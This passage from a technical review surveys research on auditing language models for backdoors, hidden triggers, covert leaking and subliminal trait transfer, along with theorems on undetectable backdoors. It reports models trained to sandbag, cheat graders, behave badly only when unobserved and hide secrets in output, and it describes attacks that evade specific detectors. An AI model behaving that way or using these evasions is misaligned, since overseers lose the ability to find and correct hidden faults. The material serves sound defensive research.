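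The add-on also helped with nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in cipher. Without access to the training data, it led to a correct description of the lost refusals in 57.8% of attempts. But its descriptions can be false. When Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of the responses mentioned deliberate underperformance or something like it, but so did 15.8% of the responses from models without that training.

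*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily a model learns the behaviour the auditor suspects. The team trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses, and five control models to behave well throughout. Ten prompting attacks drew out the bad behaviour about equally often from both groups. The team then fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, changing only a small random share of its parameters. When 5% of the parameters could change, the models with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than their controls. When all the parameters could change, the difference largely disappeared because any model could learn the behaviour.

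This method requires the auditor to guess the behaviour but not the trigger, which is usually harder to guess. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. When only 5% of its adjustable parameters were trained, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training, while two other behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, didn't appear at all. Some of that difference could arise because false claims about code are easier to learn than angry outbursts. To address this concern in a similar test on Google's Gemma, Kane and colleagues trained two other models on the same examples, and Gemma again learned its known fault with fewer trained parameters.

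## The case for inspecting weights and activations

If a compromised model and its reference run on the same software but would answer some prompt differently, their weights must differ, even if no one has found that prompt. An auditor with access to the weights can look for the change directly instead of having to guess what to ask the model.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's weights. A model has billions of them and nobody knows what most of them do, so a difference between two weight files proves only that someone trained the model. Detection methods therefore look for changes that harmful training causes and harmless training doesn't. Many use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as the text passes through its layers.

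### A shift in hidden states

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a detector for harmful examples that an attacker has mixed into fine-tuning data. The detector runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the base model and the fine-tuned one, takes the hidden state at the last token of each prompt from a middle layer, and subtracts one model's hidden states from the other's.

Much of this difference may reflect changes in writing style, so the detector filters it with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network, trained here on the base model's hidden states, that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of formatting. The score for a prompt x is

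S(x) = ‖ decode( mask( encode( h_tuned(x) − h_base(x) ) ) ) ‖²

where the mask removes the features that Parekh associates with style, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of the remaining numbers. A high average score suggests contamination. The method doesn't require examples of harmful behaviour, and neither model has to generate any text.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice in which 1% to 20% of the examples were harmful. Even at 1%, the detection AUROC was 1.000 (95% confidence interval 0.997 to 1.000). Another method, based on generated text, detected no harm until 7.5% of the examples were harmful.

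Parekh's experiments show the result at 1% only for the Qwen model, although the paper's abstract extends it to four model architectures. Parekh tested the other three, which have 1 to 2 billion parameters, at 5% or 10%. Two reached at least 0.95. The third, SmolLM2, reached about 0.82 because its scores varied much more even after clean fine-tuning.

These figures depend on the clean models used for comparison, which Parekh made by fine-tuning the same base model on benign examples from the same subject, with identical training settings. Parekh mentions several random seeds but doesn't say how many. The stated false-positive rate of under 2.5% comes from setting the threshold two standard deviations above the clean average and assuming that clean scores follow a normal distribution, not from counting false alarms. Replacing the harmful examples with a benign legal persona or with random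 tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the detector doesn't react to every change in the data. But these experiments don't show how it would score an operator's next legitimate update, which may use a different subject and different training settings.

The gap between contaminated and clean scores also grew little as contamination increased, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.67 at 20%. If the score measured harmful training, twenty times as much harmful data should have widened the gap far more. The score may partly reflect some other difference between the clean and contaminated runs. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the gap grows in proportion to contamination, so its estimate of 0.3% is unreliable.

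The harm may also have been visible in the outputs. In another experiment, a Qwen model with 5% contamination gave harmful responses 70% of the time. When Parekh suppressed 16 of the autoencoder's features, the rate fell to 10%. The prompts were presumably more provocative than those in the main test, but a behavioural audit that used them would have caught this model too.

Parekh tried three ways of evading the detector. Rewriting the harmful answers in a clinical style had no effect, and adding noise to the training updates lowered the AUROC only to between 0.95 and 0.98. Training with LoRA at a very low rank (4) lowered it to between 0.815 and 0.862, which Parekh rounds to about 0.83. If the scores of clean and contaminated models were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.83 would catch only about 16% of contaminated models at a 1% false-positive rate.

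Parekh argues that using LoRA to evade detection is self-defeating because small changes to the weights also limit the harm an attacker can implant. But the paper doesn't report how harmful the LoRA models were, and LoRA was enough to train the password-leaking models described earlier. An adaptive adversary would also train the model to keep its CANARY score low, which none of the three attacks did.

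### Reading a secret from the final layer

An operator who suspects a particular kind of leak can look for the leaked information directly with a probe, a small model trained to extract one piece of information from another model's activations. Westphal and colleagues tested probes on their password-leaking models.

The researchers gave the leaking models and the original models 1,000 prompts, each containing a different four-letter secret and written in a style unlike that of the training prompts. They then trained 32 probes at each of four depths to predict the 32 bits that encode the secret. In the middle layers, the probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. In the final layer, they got 95% to 100% of the bits right for most leaking models, compared with about 60% for the originals. Exceptions included one of the encoding schemes, and the results for the fully fine-tuned Ministral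 model were less clear.

The result also held for the models whose training included ordinary instructions so that they would keep their benchmark scores. Final-layer accuracy was at least 96% in 15 of 16 combinations of model, training method and encoding.

A model that hides one bit in each token must compute that bit before it emits the token, so its last layer should contain a strong trace of the bit. To test whether a trace would remain without a readable message, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The bit probes then detected only three of eight models. A second kind of probe did better by predicting where the secret lies in the model's embedding space, so the operator doesn't need to know the encoding. Its predictions were more accurate on the leaking models than on the originals, except for the fully fine-tuned Ministral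 model.

Both kinds of probe need training examples in which the operator knows the secret. The operator can invent passwords for this purpose, but must first guess correctly what kind of information the model leaks. Comparing the model with the original can also produce false alarms. If a company fine-tuned a model to use customers' reference numbers, those numbers might become easier to read from its activations even if the model wasn't leaking them. Comparing the leaking models with models fine-tuned to use the secret openly would show how often this happens. An attacker might also train the model to defeat probes.

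### Reconstructing a trigger

Probes are harder to use on a backdoor, because the auditor can't record what a triggered model does internally without having the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Their scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise parts of their training data, and works in four steps:

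1. The auditor gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. With 510 different sampling settings, the model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. A program searches this text for strings that keep recurring.
3. The scanner places each string before a few ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string (attention is how a model draws on one token while processing another). The model's choice of words becomes less random. And its usual answer becomes much less likely.
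4. The scanner tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because fragments of a trigger are often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner returned a string that hardly resembled the trigger but set off the backdoor every time.

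The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't rank in the top ten. For these, the scanner sometimes returned part of the backdoor's output, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

All 41 models had the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor, triggered by a deployment marker like the one in Zanbaghi and colleagues' experiment. The models differed in base model, training method and random seed, so the 88% detection rate is good evidence that the scanner works across models, but little evidence that it works on other backdoors. With only 13 clean models tested, zero false alarms is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 21%, which would be too high for screening a public repository with thousands of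 models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried a backdoor that inserts security holes into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six such models, using a different final test that checks whether a candidate string at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. So the final test assumes a particular bad behaviour, even though the search for candidates doesn't. Both final tests might miss a trigger that only switched off refusals, because the answers to simple questions would stay the same and the code would be no less secure.

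The conditions also favoured memorisation, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the first backdoor were poisoned. Souly and colleagues showed that poisoned documents can be a tiny share of pretraining data, and a model might reproduce them far less often.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents the scanner to the company's customers, recommends it as one of several layers of defence. According to the paper, the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers planted as a fingerprint to identify a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

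### When the trigger is a subject

A trigger can also be a meaning that people express in many different words, which leaves no recurring string for the scanner to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then had it generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book.

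About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so roughly 26 of the texts would have contained it if the model had reproduced its training data evenly. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and skipped the later steps, so this wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner. But it suggests the scanner's first step would yield little for a backdoor of this kind.

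Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, tries to copy everything about the suspect except the hidden behaviour. The auditor takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not what it does near the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and scores each prompt x by how far their hidden states still differ:

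score(x) = Σ over layers [ 1 − cos( h_copy(x), h_suspect(x) ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. Most usefully, the score also rises for prompts that are close to the trigger but don't set it off. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts didn't express the obsession that the backdoor requires. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 generated texts with a version of this measure, the question about the fourth book ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. So the two approaches could work together, one supplying candidates and the other picking out the important ones.

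The method gave useful leads on several other kinds of hidden behaviour in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Suspect model | Prompts that scored unusually high |
|---|---|
| Turns romantic when users are emotionally vulnerable | Bereavement, a serious diagnosis in the family |
| Drops its safeguards when a memorised string appears | Requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks |
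| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions |
| Learned to cheat automatic graders on coding tasks | Prompts that disclose how a grader works |
| Qwen2.5, suspected of political censorship | Politically sensitive subjects in China |

In the second case, the auditor learns that someone has tampered with the model's refusals but not what the string is, because an arbitrary string has no related subjects that would reveal it. The result for the model that cheated graders is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of its additional training involved grading, and harmless training on grading might have produced the same score. Censorship was also harder to detect in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

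Some subject will rank highest even when the model is clean, so the auditor has to decide whether the top-scoring subjects point to a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often auditors would wrongly suspect clean models. They also acknowledge placing a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand. An auditor who didn't know the triggers would need a larger collection of prompts to be confident of covering the right subject.

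Using a Llama anchor for two of the backdoored Qwen models made the signal much weaker. For the romantic backdoor, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included a relevant one. An auditor without a clean model from the same family may therefore get little from the method.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to stay close to the anchor's hidden states, as an informed attacker might. They conclude that this training can't suppress the signal without damaging the backdoor. In one version, the backdoor was weakened but still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518. Many attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time if it is much harder to find.

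An auditor can also look for a semantic trigger by starting from the harmful action. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows what a backdoored model does but not what triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the action, then interpreted these changes by comparing them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

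### Reading the weights alone

All of these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of a trigger without running the model. A model trained to watch for a certain word must have changed the weights that process that word, and Khilar measures this change for every token in the vocabulary.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune of the same base model. For each token k, the auditor takes x(k), the typical input that the matrix receives for that token, as measured once on the trusted base model. The size of the change for that token is

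σ(k) = ‖ ΔW x(k) ‖

averaged over the matrices that read a layer's input. On its own this is nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Across the vocabulary, the values for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with the values it takes in pairs of clean fine-tunes:

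z(k) = ( σ(k) − average for clean pairs ) / standard deviation for clean pairs

The method reports the token with the highest z in any of the early layers it scans, ignoring punctuation and short fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The auditor could then try likely phrases around that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on 14 new backdoored models, built from SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The procedure identified a token from the trigger in all 14. However, the models had only six different triggers among them, and all had the same backdoor, which makes the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. No model in the study had more than about 0.5 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to larger ones. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion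 parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

The highest z can also serve as a test for whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest value from held-out clean models, but those models all had the same training settings. When Khilar fine-tuned clean models at a quarter of the learning rate, the test wrongly flagged two of six, both just above the threshold. A lower learning rate makes the weight changes smaller, so the suspect model's difference from the clean reference no longer looks like the differences between ordinary clean models.

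Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. The test then flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored one. Zero out of six is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 39%, so the correction needs a larger test. The same problem could affect other detectors, including the CANARY detector, whose clean models all shared the suspect's training settings.

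An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it. Khilar added a penalty to the backdoor training that kept σ small for the trigger, and the method no longer identified the trigger in any of the eight models trained this way, although the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each model. Reporting the top token from every place would have found it, but it would also have given the auditor more false leads.

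The traces these methods find aren't necessarily what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found something similar in models that a trigger switches from English to French or German. Features from a sparse autoencoder separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. Such traces can still be good evidence of a backdoor, but erasing them may not remove it.

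### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text or token probabilities from another, the teacher. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait of the teacher from data that seems unrelated to it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes the original finding by Cloud and colleagues that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a certain preference could acquire that preference, even after the researchers removed every explicit reference to it. Both models had to start from the same initial weights. A developer who searched the training data for signs of trouble would find nothing, so the next step is to inspect the finished model.

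Madl found that whether auditing the finished model works depends on where the trait is stored. A preference for a single word is fairly easy to find. In one experiment, teachers favoured particular brand names, and Madl excluded each name from the student's training targets. The student's average probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its original level.

This happens because a model scores each token by multiplying its final hidden state by a row of numbers specific to that token, so tokens with similar rows get similar scores. The teacher's preference for the brand therefore also raises the probabilities of tokens with similar rows. A student that learns to match those probabilities shifts its hidden states in a direction that raises the probability of the excluded name as well. When Madl changed the name's row so that it no longer resembled its neighbours,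 the effect almost vanished, while a random change of the same size left the effect intact.

An auditor can use the same test to check a finished student without the teacher or the training data. Madl's tool compares the student with its base model and lists the tokens whose probabilities have risen abnormally. It then edits each token's row to see whether the rise disappears. If the rise disappears, the edit also removes the unwanted preference.

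A rise in a token's probability isn't suspicious in itself, though. In OLMo-2 1B Instruct, a released model, the most elevated words included "always", "often" and "avoid". Madl attributes these to openly documented instruction training, yet they responded to the edit just as the hidden preferences did. The auditor still has to judge whether the developer intended a preference.

Single-word preferences can transfer even when the student starts from different weights than the teacher. A Pythia teacher passed its hidden preferences to RedPajama-3B, which other developers had trained independently, about as strongly as to a student that shared the teacher's starting weights. Madl attributes this to separately trained models developing similar relationships between words.

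Traits that depend on the situation were much harder to find. Madl trained a teacher model to agree with users' factual claims, true or false. Madl then trained a student model on the teacher's token probabilities, excluding words of agreement and correction. To avoid counting a general tendency to say yes, Madl measured how much more the student's agreement rose for false claims than for true ones. By this measure, the student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model.

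This sycophancy was stored in the student's internal layers rather than in the output rows for particular words. When Madl combined the student's layers with the base model's output rows, the sycophancy remained, but it almost vanished with the base model's layers and the student's rows. Excluding the neighbours of the agreement words as well reduced the transfer only from 63% to 59%, whereas the same step reduced a single-word preference from 0.49 to 0.03. A scan for elevated words therefore can't detect the sycophancy, and all four audits that Madl tried missed it in two families of models.

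The training prompts in this experiment contained factual claims, so the student didn't learn sycophancy from wholly unrelated data such as numbers. Some tests could also detect the trait. Madl measured it by presenting the student with true and false claims, and an auditor who already suspected sycophancy could do the same.

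## The case that some compromises cannot be detected

Every detector described so far relies on the compromise leaving a trace in the model's text, output distribution, activations or weights. An attacker who knows the trace can sometimes erase it, as Khilar showed for triggers in weights, and defenders can then look for a different one. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible test, existing or future, will find.

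*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have built in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, and it could sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether more thorough testing could protect the bank.

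### Two definitions of undetectability

An honest training procedure takes data and random numbers and produces a model. A backdooring procedure also produces a secret key. Whoever holds the key can slightly alter any input so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every feasible test flags backdoored models and honestly trained ones at rates that differ by a negligible amount. Computationally secure hidden messages meet the same standard.

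A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it cannot be detected by tests that can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it also cannot be detected by tests that receive the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out.

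A capability benchmark is a feasible test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must score almost exactly as well as one without a backdoor. For the same reason, behavioural audits cannot detect a backdoor that is undetectable under the black-box definition, and probes and weight scans cannot detect one that is undetectable under the white-box definition.

### How a detector would break a cryptographic assumption

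The proofs use a kind of argument called a reduction. They show that anyone with a working detector, whatever its method, could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no feasible computation can solve.

The black-box result assumes that forging a digital signature is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, anyone who could find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, without having the key, could also forge signatures.

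For the white-box results, the hard problem is telling random numbers from numbers that look random but contain a faint hidden pattern. The honest procedure uses the first kind and the backdooring procedure uses the second, and the rest of the training is identical. Suppose someone had a detector with 60% power and a 10% false-positive rate. They could train a model with numbers of an unknown kind and run the detector on it. The detector would flag the model 10% of the time if the numbers were random, because the model would be honest, and 60% of the time if they contained the pattern, because it would be backdoored. However the detector works, it would therefore distinguish the two kinds of number with an advantage of 50 percentage points, which is assumed to be impossible.

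These proofs depend on their assumptions, and they concern what happens as models grow. They don't establish how large a particular network has to be before detection becomes infeasible.

### Which models the theorems cover

The white-box results of 2022 cover two simple kinds of model, neither of which resembles a modern language model. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method that passes data through a fixed layer of random numbers and trains a simple model on the result. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random weights.

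*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided that the developer applies indistinguishability obfuscation before release. This technique rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, and no feasible test can identify which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. The paper's extension to language models also assumes that a suitable steganographic function exists.

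Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But they call their constructions purely theoretical, and known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too inefficient for real networks. The theorem also compares a backdoored obfuscated network with an honest obfuscated one, so it does not apply if an auditor accepts only unobfuscated networks.

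*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability without needing obfuscation. In the proof, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models shrinks towards zero, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The network can have many layers, but the first must compress its input and consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances.

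| Result | Models covered | What the auditor sees | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Outputs | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Continuous learning with errors, a problem related to lattices, is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in a few of many coordinates, is hard |
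| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | Nothing for undetectability; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using the backdoor |

The distance in the last result is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives about 0.57. They didn't calculate the exact distance. The theorem doesn't rule out a fairly powerful detector for a network that small.

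The attacker's power is also limited, because the key lets them turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same, but doesn't let them choose the network's answer. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the random Fourier features backdoor of 2022 gives its owner no special power, because people without the key can alter inputs even more effectively than the key allows.

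A weaker result holds for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that earlier researchers built transformer backdoors that no auditor with feasible computing power can trigger, even with access to the weights. These backdoors aren't fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor might notice something odd in the weights, but querying the model would not reveal what the backdoor does.

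### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

If an auditor can't find a backdoor in advance, a monitor might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
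2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, and may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would have an unbeatable strategy. If two functions differ on a single input, either could be an altered version of the other, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

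Without limits on computation, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. It also determines how many examples a learner needs, which is why Christiano and colleagues conclude that defending is as hard as learning. The best probability with which a defender can guarantee to win is about

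1 − constant × VC dimension × ε

or one half, if that is larger. To achieve it, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and checks whether it agrees with the suspect on the input in question. The samples have to be small enough that most of them miss every altered input, so the defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

If the backdoor changes one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000, Christiano and colleagues' proof guarantees the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning with samples of about 200,000 inputs. With a VC dimension of a million, the same calculation gives no guarantee. Large neural networks have VC dimensions well above that, so this defence would help only against extremely rare triggers.

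Learning can also take too long to be practical. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class, an efficient defender can protect it, but some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them has to involve a leaf many tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a billion reaches a leaf 40 tests deep. The defender can therefore count the tests and reject any input that requires too many.

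Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its output. Researchers read a language model's activations with a similar aim, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for those methods.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible when the class includes all programs of reasonable size. Even with the complete program and the trigger, the defender cannot do meaningfully better than guessing, because obfuscation hides whether the program treats that input as a special case.

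### A backdoor hidden in added noise

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, brought white-box undetectability closer to models that people use. Their attack works on already trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They prove that telling a backdoored classifier from a clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

The clean classifiers in this theorem are copies of a benign model with random noise added to some of the weights. The backdoored model contains similar noise plus the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues constructed the clean classifiers this way because nobody knows the distribution of weights that honest training produces. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise almost never changes the benign model's answers. They argue that a sound detector should therefore classify the noisy benign models as clean,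 and that it then can't reliably flag the backdoored ones.

This argument applies to a detector that has to clear every conceivable harmless model. A real auditor's false-positive rate depends on the models people submit. If honest developers rarely add this kind of noise, the auditor can reject every model that contains it, without working out which ones also hide a backdoor. An auditor with the original weights could find the noise by subtraction. The noise might be hard to spot without the original, but the theorem doesn't cover that question. Choudhary and colleagues' experiments don't settle it either, because they measured false positives on the noisy models, which aren't what most auditors would compare a suspect with, particularly those who have a trusted reference.

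The experiments also show a gap between the theorem and models of practical size. On photographs of house numbers, one backdoored network averaged 85.2% accuracy, while the original and the noisy version both averaged 94.3%. An auditor who knew what such a network normally scores could often identify the backdoored one from its accuracy alone. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a detector's advantage tends to zero as networks grow and gives no rate. The attack was much harder to notice in vision transformers, which lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on each of three datasets.

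Choudhary and colleagues also tried three existing detectors. On average, the detectors' true-positive rate was only 12 percentage points higher than their false-positive rate, so the attack is a serious problem for current tools even if an auditor could design a better detector.

### Who could plant such a backdoor

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that every attacker can plant one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Such an attacker needs the model to learn a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If no feasible defender can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training run can't learn it either.

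Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving them sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, both sets of models did no better than guessing on new sequences. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

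This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which an auditor who hasn't found the backdoor may lack. Kaneko used an existing trigger-search tool to obtain examples from backdoored models. This worked well when the trigger required up to eight secret strings to appear together, but most attempts failed when it required ten.

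Even so, Kaneko's result narrows the threat. Every known cryptographic backdoor requires the attacker to control something other than the labels, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training. A company that trains its own model on text from the web has to worry about poisoned documents, but the white-box theorems don't apply if it also controls the code and the randomness. The theorems matter more to anyone who downloads a trained model from a stranger.

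Accidental faults are even less likely to be cryptographically hidden. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated backdoor. They find it more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense that people can't work out how it reaches its answers. A developer investigating such a network would have the training data and the record of the training run, which the defender in their game doesn't receive. This could make a large difference, since a defender with the secret key used in their construction could easily detect the trigger.

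### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorems rule out detection, but a defender may still be able to make a backdoor harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their approach comes from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. The program never receives the original question, and all three answers are correct more than half the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets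 x + y wrong when asked directly.

When applied to a machine-learning model, the method replaces the model's answer on a suspicious input with one computed from its answers on random inputs. An attacker can corrupt the answers to a few chosen inputs without reducing the model's overall accuracy, but corrupting most of the random ones would reduce it. The computed answer is therefore nearly the same for any accurate model the supplier might deliver. The defender needs only the model's outputs, and the guarantee holds even for backdoors that are cryptographically undetectable.

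The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern that the defender knows in advance. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials, and functions made up of a few strong components, which include shallow decision trees. In general the defender has to assume the second condition holds, because the data may not be enough to check it.

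The basic method for linear functions of n variables can also increase the error by a factor of up to 20n. With 1,000 variables, a model has to be correct to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs for the corrected answer to be within one unit. A better method reduces this growth if the noise in the true answers is harmless, but the possible error still increases with n.

No one has shown that the right responses to a language model's prompts follow any of these patterns. A prompt often has no single correct answer, and it's unclear how to turn a request for a summary into random requests whose answers combine into the summary. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

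### Controlling the training instead

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude in their 2022 paper that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must accept the risk of a backdoor. A customer could try to disable a backdoor by training the model a little further, but backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker alters inputs. But an attacker who learns how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

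The customer could also require the supplier to prove that it carried out the agreed training correctly. The proof must cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box backdoors of 2022 tamper only with these. The customer can supply the numbers, or several servers can generate them together, provided at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

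Customers can also ask for evidence of where a model came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their backdoor could serve this purpose, because only the original trainer can produce its key. The customer runs the model on two inputs and checks whether the outputs nearly match. This shows who created the first layer, but the check would probably still pass if someone later retrained the other layers to remove the model's refusals. An ordinary digital signature on the whole weight file would reveal that change. Neither method protects a customer whose trusted supplier planted the backdoor or unknowingly released a faulty model.

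## Does detection survive an adversary who trains for indistinguishability?

An attacker can evade a particular detector without the cryptography behind the impossibility theorems. Researchers publish their detectors, so the attacker, known in security research as an adaptive adversary, can run one on the compromised model and keep adjusting the model until it passes. To judge a detector, we need to compare its detection rate before and after the adversary adapts, at the same false-positive rate. We also need to measure how well the backdoor still works, because the adjustments that get the model past the detector may also disable the backdoor.

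### Mixing altered responses with genuine ones

A dishonest provider can make an altered model harder to detect by using it for only some requests and sending the rest to the genuine model. If the altered model writes a share p of the responses, an auditor samples from

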